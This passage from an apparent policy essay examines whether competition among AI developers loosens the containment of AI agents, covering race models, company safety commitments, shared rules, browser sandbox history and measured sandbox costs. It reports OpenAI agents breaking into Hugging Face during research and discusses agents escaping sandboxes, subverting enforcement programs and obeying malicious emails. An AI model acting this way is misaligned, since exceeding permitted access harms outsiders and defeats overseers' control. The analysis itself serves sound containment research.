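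Han and colleagues then let safe developers slow down an unsafe competitor, for instance by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to share research with it, or speed up a safe one by sharing knowledge or staff. Either response reduced their own speed. In the range where developers drift into unsafe behaviour, punishment usually worked at least as well as rewards, and it could help even when it slowed the punisher as much as the target. At low risks, however, very effective punishment also suppressed fast development that would have left the developers better off. Rewards did not have this drawback. Han and colleagues therefore preferred rewards when nobody yet knows how risky a technology is, and penalties when the risk is clearly high.

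All three papers derive their conclusions from assumed payoffs, and none measures how much business a real developer would lose by containing its agents.

### Commitments that depend on rivals

Developers have made their safety rules depend partly on what their competitors do. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company intends to apply as its models become more capable, used to include a pledge to pause development if adequate safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

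OpenAI's counterpart is its Preparedness Framework, whose April 2025 version allows the company to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and check that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Both companies' documents cover safeguards in general, not just containment.

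Anthropic's condition, which is about its lead, resembles the public-information race in *Racing to the Precipice*, where the leader's precautions equal its lead over the second team divided by its enmity. The condition is understandable, since pausing while a less careful competitor overtakes the company might not make anyone safer. But it also makes the company's restraint weakest when the race is closest, which is when the paper's model predicts the most danger.

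OpenAI's clause depends on what a competitor does, and Han and colleagues tested a simple strategy of that kind. A developer using it acts safely in the first round and then copies the other developer's previous choice. In many repeated games this strategy keeps both sides cooperating, but in their test it did not make safe outcomes more common. The unsafe developer gets ahead before the other one responds, and the other then becomes unsafe too by copying it. OpenAI's clause sets conditions beyond a competitor's unsafe choice, although OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

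People in the industry often say they cannot be careful alone. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* reports that on 4 June 2026 Anthropic urged the top laboratories to consider a coordinated pause. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to help pace the industry, according to *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit?* (Hajdari, 2026). The petition acknowledged that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, according to *AI Labs Want to Slow Risky Model Testing*, an article by the privacy-software vendor Captain Compliance that draws on reporting by POLITICO.

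This is good evidence that people at these companies believe the loss to rivals is large, but weaker evidence that they are right. A company that wants to keep going has an obvious reason to say that its competitors leave it no choice. More direct evidence comes from experts cited by KEYT, a local broadcaster in California, on the testing of new models. They said that security practices had often lagged in the industry's rush. But this doesn't show that competition was the cause rather than ordinary carelessness, since a company with no competitors can also be in a hurry.

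### The argument from competition with China

If every American developer agreed to tight limits, they would still have competitors abroad. Captain Compliance quotes Justin Boitano of NVIDIA, who told POLITICO that the rest of the world would not slow down if the United States did. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, argued in a post that a policy delaying American releases by even a month could erode the country's lead. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, who put the United States "only six to nine months ahead of China" and concluded that every month counts. Boitano and Zuckerberg are not neutral judges, since NVIDIA sells chips to AI developers and Meta is one, but their argument could still be correct.

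The argument is influential in Washington. In September 2026 Trump rejected calls to slow AI development and warned of a fierce race with China, the Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* (2026) reports. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said that rushing through regulation would mean losing that race, according to The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown*. The leading American AI companies had argued that regulation would hamper them in competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s going to be fine’* (2026). Even Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wants development to go at a pace that safeguards can match, insists that democratic countries must keep their lead. Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026) describes him as caught between the two concerns. Hajdari found no sign in July 2026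 that Beijing wanted to slow down.

Some writers agree that the American lead over China matters but doubt that the United States would lose it by being cautious. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six or seven months behind, and estimates that they would be 13 or 14 months behind without distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. The larger figure is based on computing power, of which the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much. If American companies held each new model back for six more months, Chinese developers would have to wait six more months to copy it, and the gap might hardly change. Restrictions on computing power, or on using AI to automate research, would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. The article acknowledges that there is little evidence for its estimate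 of how much distillation contributes.

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* goes further, arguing that safety measures affect the race so little that it is unclear whether they help or hurt. It starts from a tenfold American advantage in computing, which it considers worth a lead of a year or two. That lead is larger than ChinaTalk's estimate of the present gap, but closer to its estimate of what the gap would be without copying.

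Nearly all of this debate is about slowing AI development, which containment doesn't necessarily do. If isolating a test environment delays a model by a week, it takes a week off a lead that most of these writers measure in months. Applying the China argument to containment requires knowing how much delay a particular limit causes, and Boitano, Zuckerberg and Sacks were not talking about particular limits. Their argument is stronger against restrictions that slow every training run than against a rule on what an agent may contact during a test.

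The commercial argument is weaker still. 80,000 Hours reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. A business customer who finds one American company's agent too restricted will therefore probably switch to another American company, so most of r comes from competitors that the same government could regulate. Some containment might also protect the American lead. ChinaTalk lists theft of secrets and trained models among the ways Chinese developers catch up, and limits on outgoing traffic should make some of these thefts harder.

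### When containment loses no business

Competition can only loosen a limit that puts a developer at a disadvantage. If a contained agent does everything that customers want, just as quickly, and goes on sale just as early, nobody has a reason to switch to an uncontained one. Then r is near zero and the race argument doesn't apply. In the illustration above, n stays at −2 and both developers contain. *Racing to the Precipice* supports this, since the teams in its model take fewer risks when they have less to gain by skimping on safety.

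The reply works for some limits and not for others, even within one product. Customers would pay for an agent that can query the live payroll database, but not for one that can change the computer's startup files. Competition would therefore probably leave a rule against changing those files alone and loosen a rule against querying the database, perhaps by leading the developer to add one permitted address after another while still describing the agent as sandboxed. In testing and training, containment can lose business only by making a product late or less capable, which is a bigger concern in a long training run than in a short test.

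But developers may leave their systems uncontained even when r is zero. If the two developers in the illustration bore 10% of the harm instead of 25%, n would be 13 − 4 − 5 = 4, and neither would contain its system. A monopolist would make the same choice. So competition isn't necessarily the reason a company does without a sandbox, and removing competition wouldn't necessarily lead the company to use one.

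A developer's beliefs about its competitors also matter, because it has to guess r when it makes its decision. Han and colleagues warned that believing there is a race can lead people to cut corners whether or not the race is real. Developers can look up the default settings of each other's agents, so they shouldn't be badly wrong about those. They know much less about how other laboratories isolate their training runs, and a developer that wrongly assumes the others are careless there may loosen its own limits to keep up.

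## The view that containment needs shared rules to become standard

Shared rules could spare developers from guessing how carefully their competitors isolate training runs. The rules might be an industry standard, a law, or a condition that a platform owner sets for the programs it sells. Supporters of such rules need only believe that every developer might prefer tight limits for everyone and still be unwilling to adopt them first, not that developers are reckless.

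Askell and colleagues made the general case in 2019, in the same paper that listed ordinary business reasons for making products safe. They asked why drug companies, which also profit from reaching the market early, do not race to the bottom on safety. They thought the most plausible answer was that regulation, liability and market forces have together made safety failures expensive for companies in established industries, so these companies still race, but with a higher minimum level of safety.

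Developers can cooperate in this sense by each keeping up an acceptable level of safety while still competing on everything else. Askell and colleagues also didn't think every problem of this kind needs solving. Companies in a price war would all be better off if they stopped, but their customers benefit from the lower prices, and antitrust law exists to protect that sort of competition. Weak containment is different because much of the harm falls on people who get nothing in return.

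The argument depends on there being an advantage to entering the market first. Askell and colleagues acknowledged that there may not be one, since a company that enters late can learn from the leader's research and face fewer surprises from regulators. If late entrants do well in AI, a developer that spends three months finishing its sandbox loses little, and voluntary containment is more likely than they suggest.

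### Five factors that make cooperation easier

Askell and colleagues described the choice with a formula. Applied to containment, a developer can end up in a situation where both it and its competitor contain their systems (worth a to the developer), only it does (b), only the competitor does (c), or neither does (d). If p is the probability it gives to the competitor containing, it should contain when

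p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

Anything that raises p, a or b, or lowers c or d, makes cooperation more likely, and these are the paper's five factors.

"High trust" means a higher p. Trust is mainly a problem for training and internal testing, which competitors cannot see. Developers could publish more about how they isolate these, or let outsiders inspect them. Askell and colleagues warned that both trust and distrust tend to reinforce themselves, because when a company visibly trusts its competitors less, they have reason to trust it less too.

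"Shared upside" means an increase in a, the value of everyone containing. Businesses might use agents for more of their work if no major developer's agent had a reputation for escaping. Developers could also share the engineering costs of a common sandbox.

"Low exposure" means that a developer loses less by being the only one to contain its AI systems, which raises b. Most of this loss comes from customers who leave for a less restricted agent, so a rule that keeps such agents off the market would reduce it.

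"Low advantage" means a lower c, the reward for being the only one that doesn't contain. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a companion post by Askell, Brundage and Jack Clark, gives the example of USB connectors. A manufacturer gains nothing from an unusual connector, because it won't fit most devices. By contrast, users currently often gain by leaving a sandbox, because some common programming tools fail inside it. They would gain less if the makers of those tools designed them for a standard sandbox.

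A "shared downside" means that all developers suffer if none of them contains its AI systems. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, American nuclear companies created and paid for the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects their plants, because they all stood to lose from public distrust. A serious escape by one developer's AI agent could likewise bring restrictions on all developers.

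The factors depend on each other. In the earlier illustration with two developers, building trust is useful only after something else has changed the payoffs. With a at 2, b at −4, c at 6 and d at 0, containing is worse by 4 at every value of p, so no amount of trust would be enough. If c fell from 6 to 1, a developer would contain once it was more than 80% confident that its competitor would. If b also rose from −4 to −1, the threshold would fall to 50%.

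Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, thinks people are too quick to assume the worst payoffs. His essay is about slowing AI development, not containment. In his example, the probability of human extinction is 50% if a country rushes and builds superintelligence first, 60% if a competitor gets there first, and 10% if neither rushes. If the competitor is rushing, it may make sense to rush too. If the competitor is waiting, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk, which may not be worth any advantage. Each side then wants to do what the other does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, and it is easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma. However, people who assume the other side will rush can make it come true.

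Developers probably have less incentive to match a careful competitor on containment than in Carlsmith's example, where the risk is extinction. A developer whose agent damages another company's systems suffers far less, so fear of disaster alone may not be enough, and penalties or lost customers would have to provide more of the incentive. Carlsmith also notes that someone who doesn't believe in the risk will rush whatever the others do.

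### Standards for entering a market

The companion post's example of low exposure is lead solder. The European Union's RoHS directive restricts hazardous substances in electronics, so manufacturers had to switch to lead-free solder to sell there. A manufacturer that kept using lead couldn't sell those products in the EU, so the manufacturers that had switched lost no EU customers to it and had little reason to worry about whether others were complying.

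A rule for AI agents could work the same way. Suppose a large market allowed only agents whose network access is off until the customer turns it on. Every developer selling there would face the same restriction, so none would lose business in that market by accepting it. The rule would also apply to developers wherever they were based. This matters because Askell and colleagues expected that AI companies could relocate fairly easily, which might lead countries to compete by offering lenient regulation.

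But while inspectors can test solder for lead, they can't tell from a finished agent whether its developer trained it in a well-isolated environment, because a carelessly trained agent may behave the same way. An escape during training can also harm outsiders before there is any product to keep off the market. Entry standards are therefore promising for default settings and for what a product can reach, but rules on training would require someone to examine what developers do inside their laboratories.

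### Joining a scheme and obeying it

A developer might refuse such examination, or accept it and then cheat. A simple model, the "regulator's dilemma", treats these as separate decisions. The developer can stay outside a scheme, join and follow its rules, or join and secretly break them. The model sets the value of staying outside at zero.

Let V be the value of membership, such as access to a market or the assurance that competitors accept the same limits. C is the cost of following the rules, G is any extra gain from breaking them, and H is the cost of hiding it. A penalty of F falls on a cheat with probability D and, by mistake, on an honest member with probability E. Then

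following is worth V − C − E × F

cheating is worth V + G − H − D × F

If cheats are more likely to pay the penalty than honest members are, following the rules is better than cheating when F is greater than (G + C − H) / (D − E). Following the rules is better than staying outside when F is less than (V − C) / E. The penalty therefore has to be large enough to deter cheats but small enough that honest developers will join despite the risk of being penalized unfairly.

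Some invented figures, in millions of dollars, show how this can fail. If V = 50, C = 20, G = 35, H = 5, D = 0.5 and E = 0.05, any penalty between about 111 and 600 works. If inspectors catch only one cheat in ten, the penalty must exceed 1,000 to deter cheating, but honest developers will stay outside if it is above 600, so no penalty works. The scheme also fails if V falls to 25 because few competitors have joined. Honest developers will then accept a penalty of no more than 100, which is too small to deter cheats even if inspectors catch half of them.

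Better detection is therefore more useful than higher fines, because it deters cheats without frightening away anyone else. Violations are easy to detect in a product's default settings but hard to detect in training runs. Mistaken penalties are a particular danger with containment, because a careful developer may suffer an escape through a flaw that nobody knew about. If the authorities treat every escape as a violation, E will be high and developers will have a reason to conceal their accidents. It would be better to penalize developers for a missing or neglected boundary than for every boundary that fails.

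The model covers one developer making one decision. A law would change that decision considerably, because the developer could then opt out only by giving up the market. Some evidence from other industries suggests that legal backing helps. Askell and colleagues compared INPO with Responsible Care, a voluntary programme in the American chemical industry. Most observers consider INPO the more successful. One possible reason is its agreement with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a government agency that can monitor the programme and impose real penalties. But this comparison covers only two programmes, and INPO may have done better because nuclear companies were more afraid of another accident.

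### If-then commitments

Experts have agreed on containment in principle since at least 2023, when Jonas Schuett and colleagues asked 51 specialists from AI laboratories, universities and civil society whether laboratories should adopt each of 50 practices. One was containing models with sufficiently dangerous capabilities, for example by cutting them off from outside networks. On average, respondents agreed with every practice. But agreeing in a survey does not commit a laboratory to act, and how many models would be contained depends on what counts as sufficiently dangerous.

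If-then commitments are an attempt to decide that in advance. Holden Karnofsky, whose idea of tool AI Gwern had criticised, described them in a September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. A developer promises to put safeguards Y in place if a model has capability X, and to delay releasing or even developing the model until it has done so. Karnofsky's main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. The trigger might be a model that gives a malicious non-expert with perhaps $50,000 and six months a better than 10% chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer would then have to ensure that determined users could not extract such help from any version it offered, and that terrorists were very unlikely to steal the model.

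A conditional containment rule might require developers to run a model only on machines with no connection to outside networks if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software. People who expect such models soon and people who never expect them could both agree to this, since the second group would expect to do little more than run the tests. Weak models would not face strict limits, which should make developers less inclined to resist the rule.

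However, the developer has to test a model to find out whether it has the capability, and a test of hacking ability is one of the most dangerous times to have weak containment, so the safeguard has to be ready before anyone knows whether the model needs it. Karnofsky's solution is a buffer, in which easier tests trigger the safeguards when the dangerous capability seems fairly near but is not yet clearly present. But a test can underestimate a model if the testers don't find the right instructions or tools for it, so he thought nobody could ever completely rule out a dangerous capability.

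Karnofsky expected companies to experiment with voluntary commitments for a year or two, after which formal standards and outside audits would become more important. Regulators could then adopt whatever had proved practical. He didn't expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from pursuing large commercial opportunities. Early commitments could include an escape clause that let a developer abandon its promises if a competitor that had made none was close to overtaking it. Such a clause makes the commitment less risky for the developer but gives competitors less reason to trust it.

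Anthropic dropped its pause pledge about seventeen months after the primer appeared, which supports his doubts about voluntary promises. The if-then format can still be useful in a law or an enforceable standard, where a developer cannot drop the promised action when it becomes inconvenient.

### How isolation became standard in browsers and on the Mac

Software companies have made isolation standard before, and the history only partly supports the case for shared rules. When Google introduced Chrome in 2008, the browser interpreted web pages inside a sandbox. Chromium Blog's *A new approach to browser security* (2008) explained that Google did this because programmers can hardly write perfect code for a project of that size, and because a browser spends most of its time processing material that may be malicious.

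In *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser*, Barth, Jackson and Reis wrote that Chrome's main competitors, Internet Explorer 7, Firefox 3 and Safari 3.1, each ran as a single unit, so an attacker who took over any part of the browser got the privileges of the whole. They found 54 flaws publicly disclosed over one year that let an attacker run arbitrary code in these browsers. Chrome's design would have contained 38 of them, or about 70%. All three worked for Google at the time, but they used public records and explained how they classified the flaws.

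They also insisted that existing websites work as before inside the sandbox. Researchers had already built browsers with stronger isolation, but these broke many sites or, in one case, protected only sites whose owners published a special file. Chrome passed 99% of the more than 10,000 compatibility tests that Google's team ran, and the team visited the 500 most popular websites by hand to fix whatever didn't work. Website owners didn't have to do anything, and over the following decade many other browsers adopted a similar design.

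The 2008 sandbox protected the user's computer but did not reliably protect websites from each other. Pages from several sites could share a process (a running program with its own section of memory), so a malicious page that got past the browser's checks might read data from the user's bank. Google worked for years on Site Isolation, which gives each site separate processes. Then researchers discovered Spectre and Meltdown, processor weaknesses that let a program read memory it should not see, even if the browser has no bugs. Google launched Site Isolation in July 2018, according to Chromium Blog's *Recent Site Isolation improvements* (2019). Chromium's documentation, *Site Isolation*, lists it as on by default for all sites on desktop.

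In *Site Isolation*, Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov (2019) compared two large groups of Chrome users over two weeks, one with the feature and one without. With Site Isolation, total memory use was 9–13% higher, and pages took at most 2.25% longer to start appearing. Returning to an earlier page slowed by up to 28%. In a laboratory test with a single tab open, a page that drew on many other sites needed 89% more memory, but few people browse like that. The project also required almost 450,000 lines of code. The Chrome team accepted the extra memory use because the attacks were so serious.

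Browser makers first responded to Spectre by making clocks less precise and disabling a feature that some web applications relied on, including the design program AutoCAD. Google also added protections that slowed some programs by up to 15%. Site Isolation let Google restore the clocks' precision and the disabled feature, and remove those protections. Anthropic similarly claims that a tight boundary around an agent lets developers relax other restrictions, but Google had measurements to support its claim.

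gHacks' *Firefox's Project Fission* reported that Mozilla, which competes with Google through its Firefox browser, was adopting Google's approach even though it would take work from nearly every Firefox engineering team. Competition between browser makers was tightening containment, whereas the race models predict that competition between AI developers will loosen it.

Since June 2012, Apple has required other companies to isolate programs sold through its Mac App Store in a sandbox and declare what kinds of access the programs need. Some programs lost features as a result. The rule was a market-entry standard like the one in the lead-solder example, but some developers left the store because they could still sell to Mac users directly.

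| Change | Who bore most of the cost | What prompted it | Who made it the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome's sandbox, 2008 | Google's engineers | Attacks through flaws in browsers | A new competitor |
| Site Isolation, 2018 | Google's engineers, and users through memory | Spectre and Meltdown | The browser's maker, with a competitor following |
| Mac App Store sandbox, 2012 | Companies selling through the store | Apple's own policy | The platform owner |

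None of these defaults came from a law. The two browser cases are good evidence that developers will adopt containment voluntarily when it removes almost nothing that users want. In the Mac App Store, where isolation did remove features, it became standard only because the platform owner required it.

Containment limits AI agents more than web pages, because a page needs very little from the computer that displays it, while much of an agent's value comes from its access to files, accounts and networks. The closest thing to an agent in a 2008 browser was a plug-in such as Flash Player, which could use the camera and microphone and write to the disk. By default, Chrome ran plug-ins outside the sandbox with the user's full privileges, because many would not have worked inside it. Barth and colleagues could offer only an experimental setting for containing them. Reis and colleagues later noted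 that the most vulnerable plug-ins were disappearing from the web. That helped browser makers, but agent developers can't expect demand for access to disappear.

The victims are also different. A flaw in a browser mostly harms the people who chose that browser, and outside researchers constantly look for such flaws and report them. An agent that escapes during training may harm strangers, and no outsider will have seen the sandbox it escaped from. The history of browsers is therefore better evidence of how developers will contain the products they sell than of how they will isolate their training runs.

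### Objections to shared rules

Containment rules could protect the largest companies from competition. A boundary costs roughly the same to build whether it serves a thousand customers or a hundred million, and few new companies could manage a project like Site Isolation, so established developers might even welcome a demanding standard. One reply is that an if-then rule applies only to developers whose models reach the dangerous capability, and a company that can afford to train such a model can probably afford to contain it. Developers can also share the work. Google published the code behind Chrome, so other browser makers could build on it, and a standard sandbox for agents could be free too.

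The first reply will weaken over time. Karnofsky expected any given level of capability to become cheaper, so a fixed threshold will gradually include smaller companies. Exempting them would also be risky, because a small developer's escaped agent is no less harmful. Free, well-tested containment software therefore looks like the better answer, though somebody would have to pay for it.

Rules may also lead developers to produce paperwork without improving containment. The companion post to Askell and colleagues' paper describes a hypothetical company that sells software for drones. The software's failure rate satisfies the regulator, but a feature that is supposed to explain the drone's decisions is misleading, and nobody at the regulator has the expertise to notice until a catastrophe. A containment rule could fail in a similar way if a developer had an impressive document about its sandbox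 but let the system connect to a long list of outside addresses.

Regulators can reduce this problem by testing the boundary. Karnofsky describes "red teams", specialists who try to defeat a safeguard and approve it only if they fail. To test containment, they would try to get out of the sandbox. Their failure would show only that this team couldn't escape in the time available, but regulators would still learn more from it than from a description of the sandbox. Askell and colleagues acknowledged that regulators who understand the technology poorly can discourage useful work or even increase the risk. A rule that banned network access for every agent, for instance, might drive customers to uncontained agents from unregulated sellers.

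A more fundamental worry is that better containment gives a system's keepers more control over what may be a very powerful tool, because it prevents the system from doing what they haven't permitted. Carlsmith is particularly concerned that international efforts to restrain AI would concentrate power and centralize development. He thinks this concern applies less to a single developer that restrains itself, because the pressure to centralize comes mostly from having to restrain everyone.

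Rules on containment seem less dangerous in this respect than an international halt, because each developer can isolate its own systems and the number of developers doesn't have to fall. The danger would return if the rules were so demanding that only one or two companies could meet them, or if a government required all powerful models to run in its own facilities. A sandbox doesn't limit what its owner tells the system inside to do, so the people in charge would still need separate checks even if containment were perfect.

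Carlsmith is fairly pessimistic about regulation within a single country, and more so about international regulation. He thinks a company whose work could endanger everyone should first have to satisfy a neutral third party with a safety case at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight. No international authority has the power to require this of countries, and he doubts that creating one would be desirable, even if it greatly reduced the risk from AI.

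## How much capability and effort containment costs

Noosphere89 expected developers to contain their systems because they would lose almost nothing by doing so. People who expect competition to loosen containment think developers would lose a lot, mainly work that customers would have paid for. Engineers have since measured some of these losses on working agents. They know most about how much containment slows agents, which is the easiest to measure, and much less about the tasks it prevents or the effort of maintaining it.

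### Running speed

An agent's sandbox is often a container, which keeps a program's files and processes apart from those of other programs. Containers on the same machine share its kernel, the core of the operating system, so a kernel bug affects all of them (*Tracekit Box*, 2026). Software called gVisor gives more protection by placing a substitute kernel between the program and the real one. A lightweight virtual machine, or microVM, goes further by imitating a complete but very simple computer. *Tracekit Box* describes a system that runs agents in microVMs using software called Firecracker, and gives Firecracker's start-up times as in the low hundreds of milliseconds.

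How much start-up time matters depends on the job. *Sandlock* (2026), which proposes a lighter kind of sandbox for Linux, argues that containers and microVMs are excessive for a Python command that runs for 50 milliseconds. If a microVM took 200 milliseconds to start, the command would take five times as long. But if an agent kept the same microVM for a 90-second task, start-up would add only about 0.2%.

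*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes a healthcare technology company that runs nine agents, and estimates that gVisor adds about 2 to 5 milliseconds each time an agent opens a network connection. The agent then waits 500 to 3,000 milliseconds for the language model to respond, so the delay is at most about 1% of the wait. gVisor adds more overhead when agents read files in sequence, roughly 20 to 40%, but these agents spend little of their time doing so. The figures are approximate, and they come from Maiti, who designed the system and also runs a technology company. gVisor may slow coding agents more, because they read many files when they build a program. *Sandlock* warns that it can slow down some build tools or stop them working properly.

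*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed measurements. In many sandboxes, the program that enforces the rules on files and network access depends on the same operating system as the agent, so an agent that takes it over can get around the rules. Airlock puts the agent and the enforcing program in separate virtual machines, and the processor's hardware protects each from the other and from the computer they run on. All the agent's network traffic and stored files must pass through the enforcing program's virtual machine, which checks each request, holds the credentials and keeps a log.

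Taken by themselves, these extra steps look slow. Large data transfers between the agent and the enforcing program ran 51–70% slower than inside a single virtual machine. When the agent had to wait for each small piece of data to reach the disk, writing took 2.5 times as long. Other file operations had an overhead of 14% or less.

The researchers then ran 12 tasks with OpenClaw, an agent program that used OpenAI's model GPT-6.1 Sol over the internet. They repeated each task six times in an ordinary sandbox and six times in Airlock. This is how the average task divided up, in seconds:

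| | Ordinary sandbox | Airlock |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the model | 65.9 | 65.2 |
| Remote tools, such as web search | 4.3 | 5.5 |
| Work on the local machine | 15.5 | 20.7 |
| Total | 85.7 | 91.4 |

Airlock made the local work take 33% longer, but the whole task took only 7% longer because the agent spent most of its time waiting for the model. With a further option, an outside service stores a record of each new connection before the connection can open, so that nobody can alter the record later. This added about a quarter of a second per connection and brought the total task time to 95 seconds, 11% longer than with the ordinary sandbox.

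These percentages are less precise than they look. Tasks that used the disk heavily finished 4% sooner in Airlock, probably because the agent happened to take fewer steps. The researchers compared a very strong sandbox with an ordinary one and didn't run an agent without any sandbox. They tested on a development board and expect the overhead to be lower on production hardware. Four of the eight authors work for Microsoft, which makes processors that could run Airlock, so the company might benefit from a low figure. But the researchers also published the component tests, which make Airlock look worse than the total does.

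Noosphere89 was roughly right about speed for agents like these. A company that already sandboxes its agents can apparently get much stronger isolation with a delay that few users would notice. The 2022 argument, however, was about a different kind of sandbox, which hides all information about the outside world.

This result depends on the model being slow. If the model responded ten times as fast and nothing else changed, the average task in the ordinary sandbox would take about 26 seconds, and the 5 extra seconds of local work in Airlock would add 20% instead of 6%. As models get faster, developers will have more reason to care about sandbox speed.

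### The price of the machine

A sandbox also uses processors and memory, which cost money. In *TideSand*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) compared this expense with the cost of the model itself on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents. Processors and memory made up 16.4% of the total cost of running an agent with GPT-6 Sol, 33.5% with GPT-6.1 Sol and 74.2% with GPT-6 Luna.

These percentages mainly reflect how cheap some models have become. They don't measure the cost of isolation, because an uncontained agent also needs a computer and would use much the same processors to compile a program. Li and colleagues looked up the cheapest model that could complete at least half the tasks in an earlier version of the benchmark. Among models released in November 2025, the cheapest cost $4.50 per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Among those released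 in July 2026, it cost 11 cents. The price of renting a processor barely changed over roughly the same period.

Isolation adds to this expense when each agent has a fixed share of a machine, because the share sits mostly idle while the agent waits for its model. Li and colleagues' system gives idle capacity to other agents by moving a waiting agent's memory to disk and restoring it before the agent needs it. The same hardware then completed 3.8 to 10 times as much work as it did with fixed shares. A developer could avoid much of this waste and keep the sandboxes.

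However, crude sharing of a machine can harm agents' work. If an agent is trying to make a program faster and another agent takes half its processors during a test, the first agent may mistake a good change for a bad one. Li and colleagues avoid this by delaying a command until enough capacity is free, which looks to the agent like a slow response from the model. Their system runs agents in containers, although they say microVMs could be used instead. Any developer that puts more agents on each machine also relies more on the boundaries between them.

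### Lost tasks

None of these measurements shows whether a contained agent can still do its job. Abdollahi and colleagues timed their agents but did not check whether the answers were correct. An agent that gave up early because it couldn't reach a website might have lowered the average time.

*SideKernel* (2026) comes closer to measuring lost tasks. It ran 23 tests on each of five sandboxes for coding agents to check whether things a programmer might want still work inside them. Docker Sandboxes and SideKernel, the paper's own product, each passed 19. SmolVM, Microsandbox and Shuru each passed 12.

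All of these products offer isolation, so the gap of seven tests suggests that many of the losses depend on how much work the makers put into compatibility, and partly on what they built the product for. SideKernel tries to reproduce the experience of working directly on a Mac. SmolVM and Microsandbox are mainly for developers who control a sandbox from their own programs, so it isn't surprising that they did worse on a test of everyday use. The paper warns against generalizing beyond the barriers it tested, and the makers of one of the products wrote it, so they had an incentive to test what their product does well. Still, even the two best products failed four tests.

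A better experiment would give the same agent the same tasks with and without its restrictions, and count how many it completed correctly. The result would largely depend on the choice of tasks. A sandbox without network access would seem not to reduce the agent's usefulness at all if every task resembled fixing a formula in the payroll program, but would seem to halve it if half the tasks resembled finding out why last month's payments failed. A developer who wants to know how much containment would hurt its business has to use tasks in the proportions that its customers request.

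Maiti's system illustrates how a company can restrict its agents without giving up much. The research and development agents may contact the company that provides their model, a code-hosting site, and a project-management service. Operations agents may contact the model provider and two messaging services. A development agent therefore can't message colleagues, but it probably doesn't need to. This works for agents with one fixed role, but a general assistant that both books travel and compares suppliers would need a much longer list of permitted services.

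Airlock, like any such list of addresses, doesn't protect against an agent misusing a service that it is allowed to contact. Other designs try to control what an agent does with information it has read. CaMeL, which Abdollahi and colleagues describe as complementary to their own work, takes the plan for a task from a trusted source and keeps it separate from the untrusted material that the agent's tools return. It then checks each action before the agent takes it. An agent built this way could read a malicious email without obeying it, even if it had permission to send messages. But people often want an agent to act on what it reads, for example by doing whatever the accountant's latest email asks. The more strictly a design separates reading from deciding, the harder such requests become to carry out, so designs like CaMeL may prevent an agent from doing some tasks that it could do in an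 ordinary sandbox.

### Building and maintaining a boundary

Containment requires work even after the sandbox is installed. At the company Maiti describes, engineers prepared an initial setup for the agents on 3 February 2026, a hardened version on 16 February and another on 9 March, and aimed for a more thorough redesign after that. An automated audit found four serious problems with how the agents stored credentials. One agent's settings file contained 12 keys to outside services. The audit also found that agents were running different versions of the same software and that engineers had applied security measures to only some machines.

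Network rules need regular attention too. Large websites change their IP addresses, so a rule based on those addresses eventually blocks a permitted site unless someone updates it. Developers also ask for temporary exceptions when they try a new service, and someone has to approve each one and remember to remove it later.

Airlock's designers had to change the operating-system kernels of both virtual machines and some of the firmware, the basic software built into the hardware. They based it on processor technology from Arm, and extending it to Intel and AMD processors would require those companies' cooperation. Ordinary agents such as Claude Code and Codex can run inside it without modification, so, as with Chrome's sandbox, specialists do most of the work once and leave very little for users to do.

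Containment is harder for frontier developers because their research changes constantly. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that stricter standards for its research environments had taken substantial engineering work and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, the company paused runs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored limited code execution fairly quickly, but then had to examine each type of work separately to decide whether it could resume. An anonymous OpenAI security engineer cited by the Greek technology outlet Infocom said that thousands of researchers build, alter and test these training environments, which need many different tools and resources. Restrictions that suit one experiment may therefore prevent another from working.

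OpenAI's "great cost" is the company's own assertion, and after a public failure a developer may want people to know how much it is sacrificing. But the description of examining the work piece by piece is plausible, and it fits what the engineer said about the variety of the work. Some of the expense also came from adding containment to an existing laboratory. Adding Site Isolation to Chrome took Google years for similar reasons. A developer that required strict isolation from the start might have spent less in total, although its researchers would have had to accept the limits from their first day.

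### Training without the live internet

In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it would train its frontier models without access to the live internet, because of what its agents had done with that access. The agents instead use an "offline world", a large indexed collection of stored web pages. They still have browsers, coding environments and other programs to practise with, but can communicate only with agents they are authorized to contact. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, the company considers the live internet unnecessary for training and for "most evaluation". It plans to keep training offline until better safeguards justify more access.

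A model in the offline world can read a vast amount about people, businesses and technology, and loses only the ability to affect them. OpenAI already does something similar for customers when Codex answers web searches from a stored index. If OpenAI is right, this greatly weakens one of the main objections to containment, which is the assumption by critics of Noosphere89 that an isolated system would be ignorant and therefore less useful.

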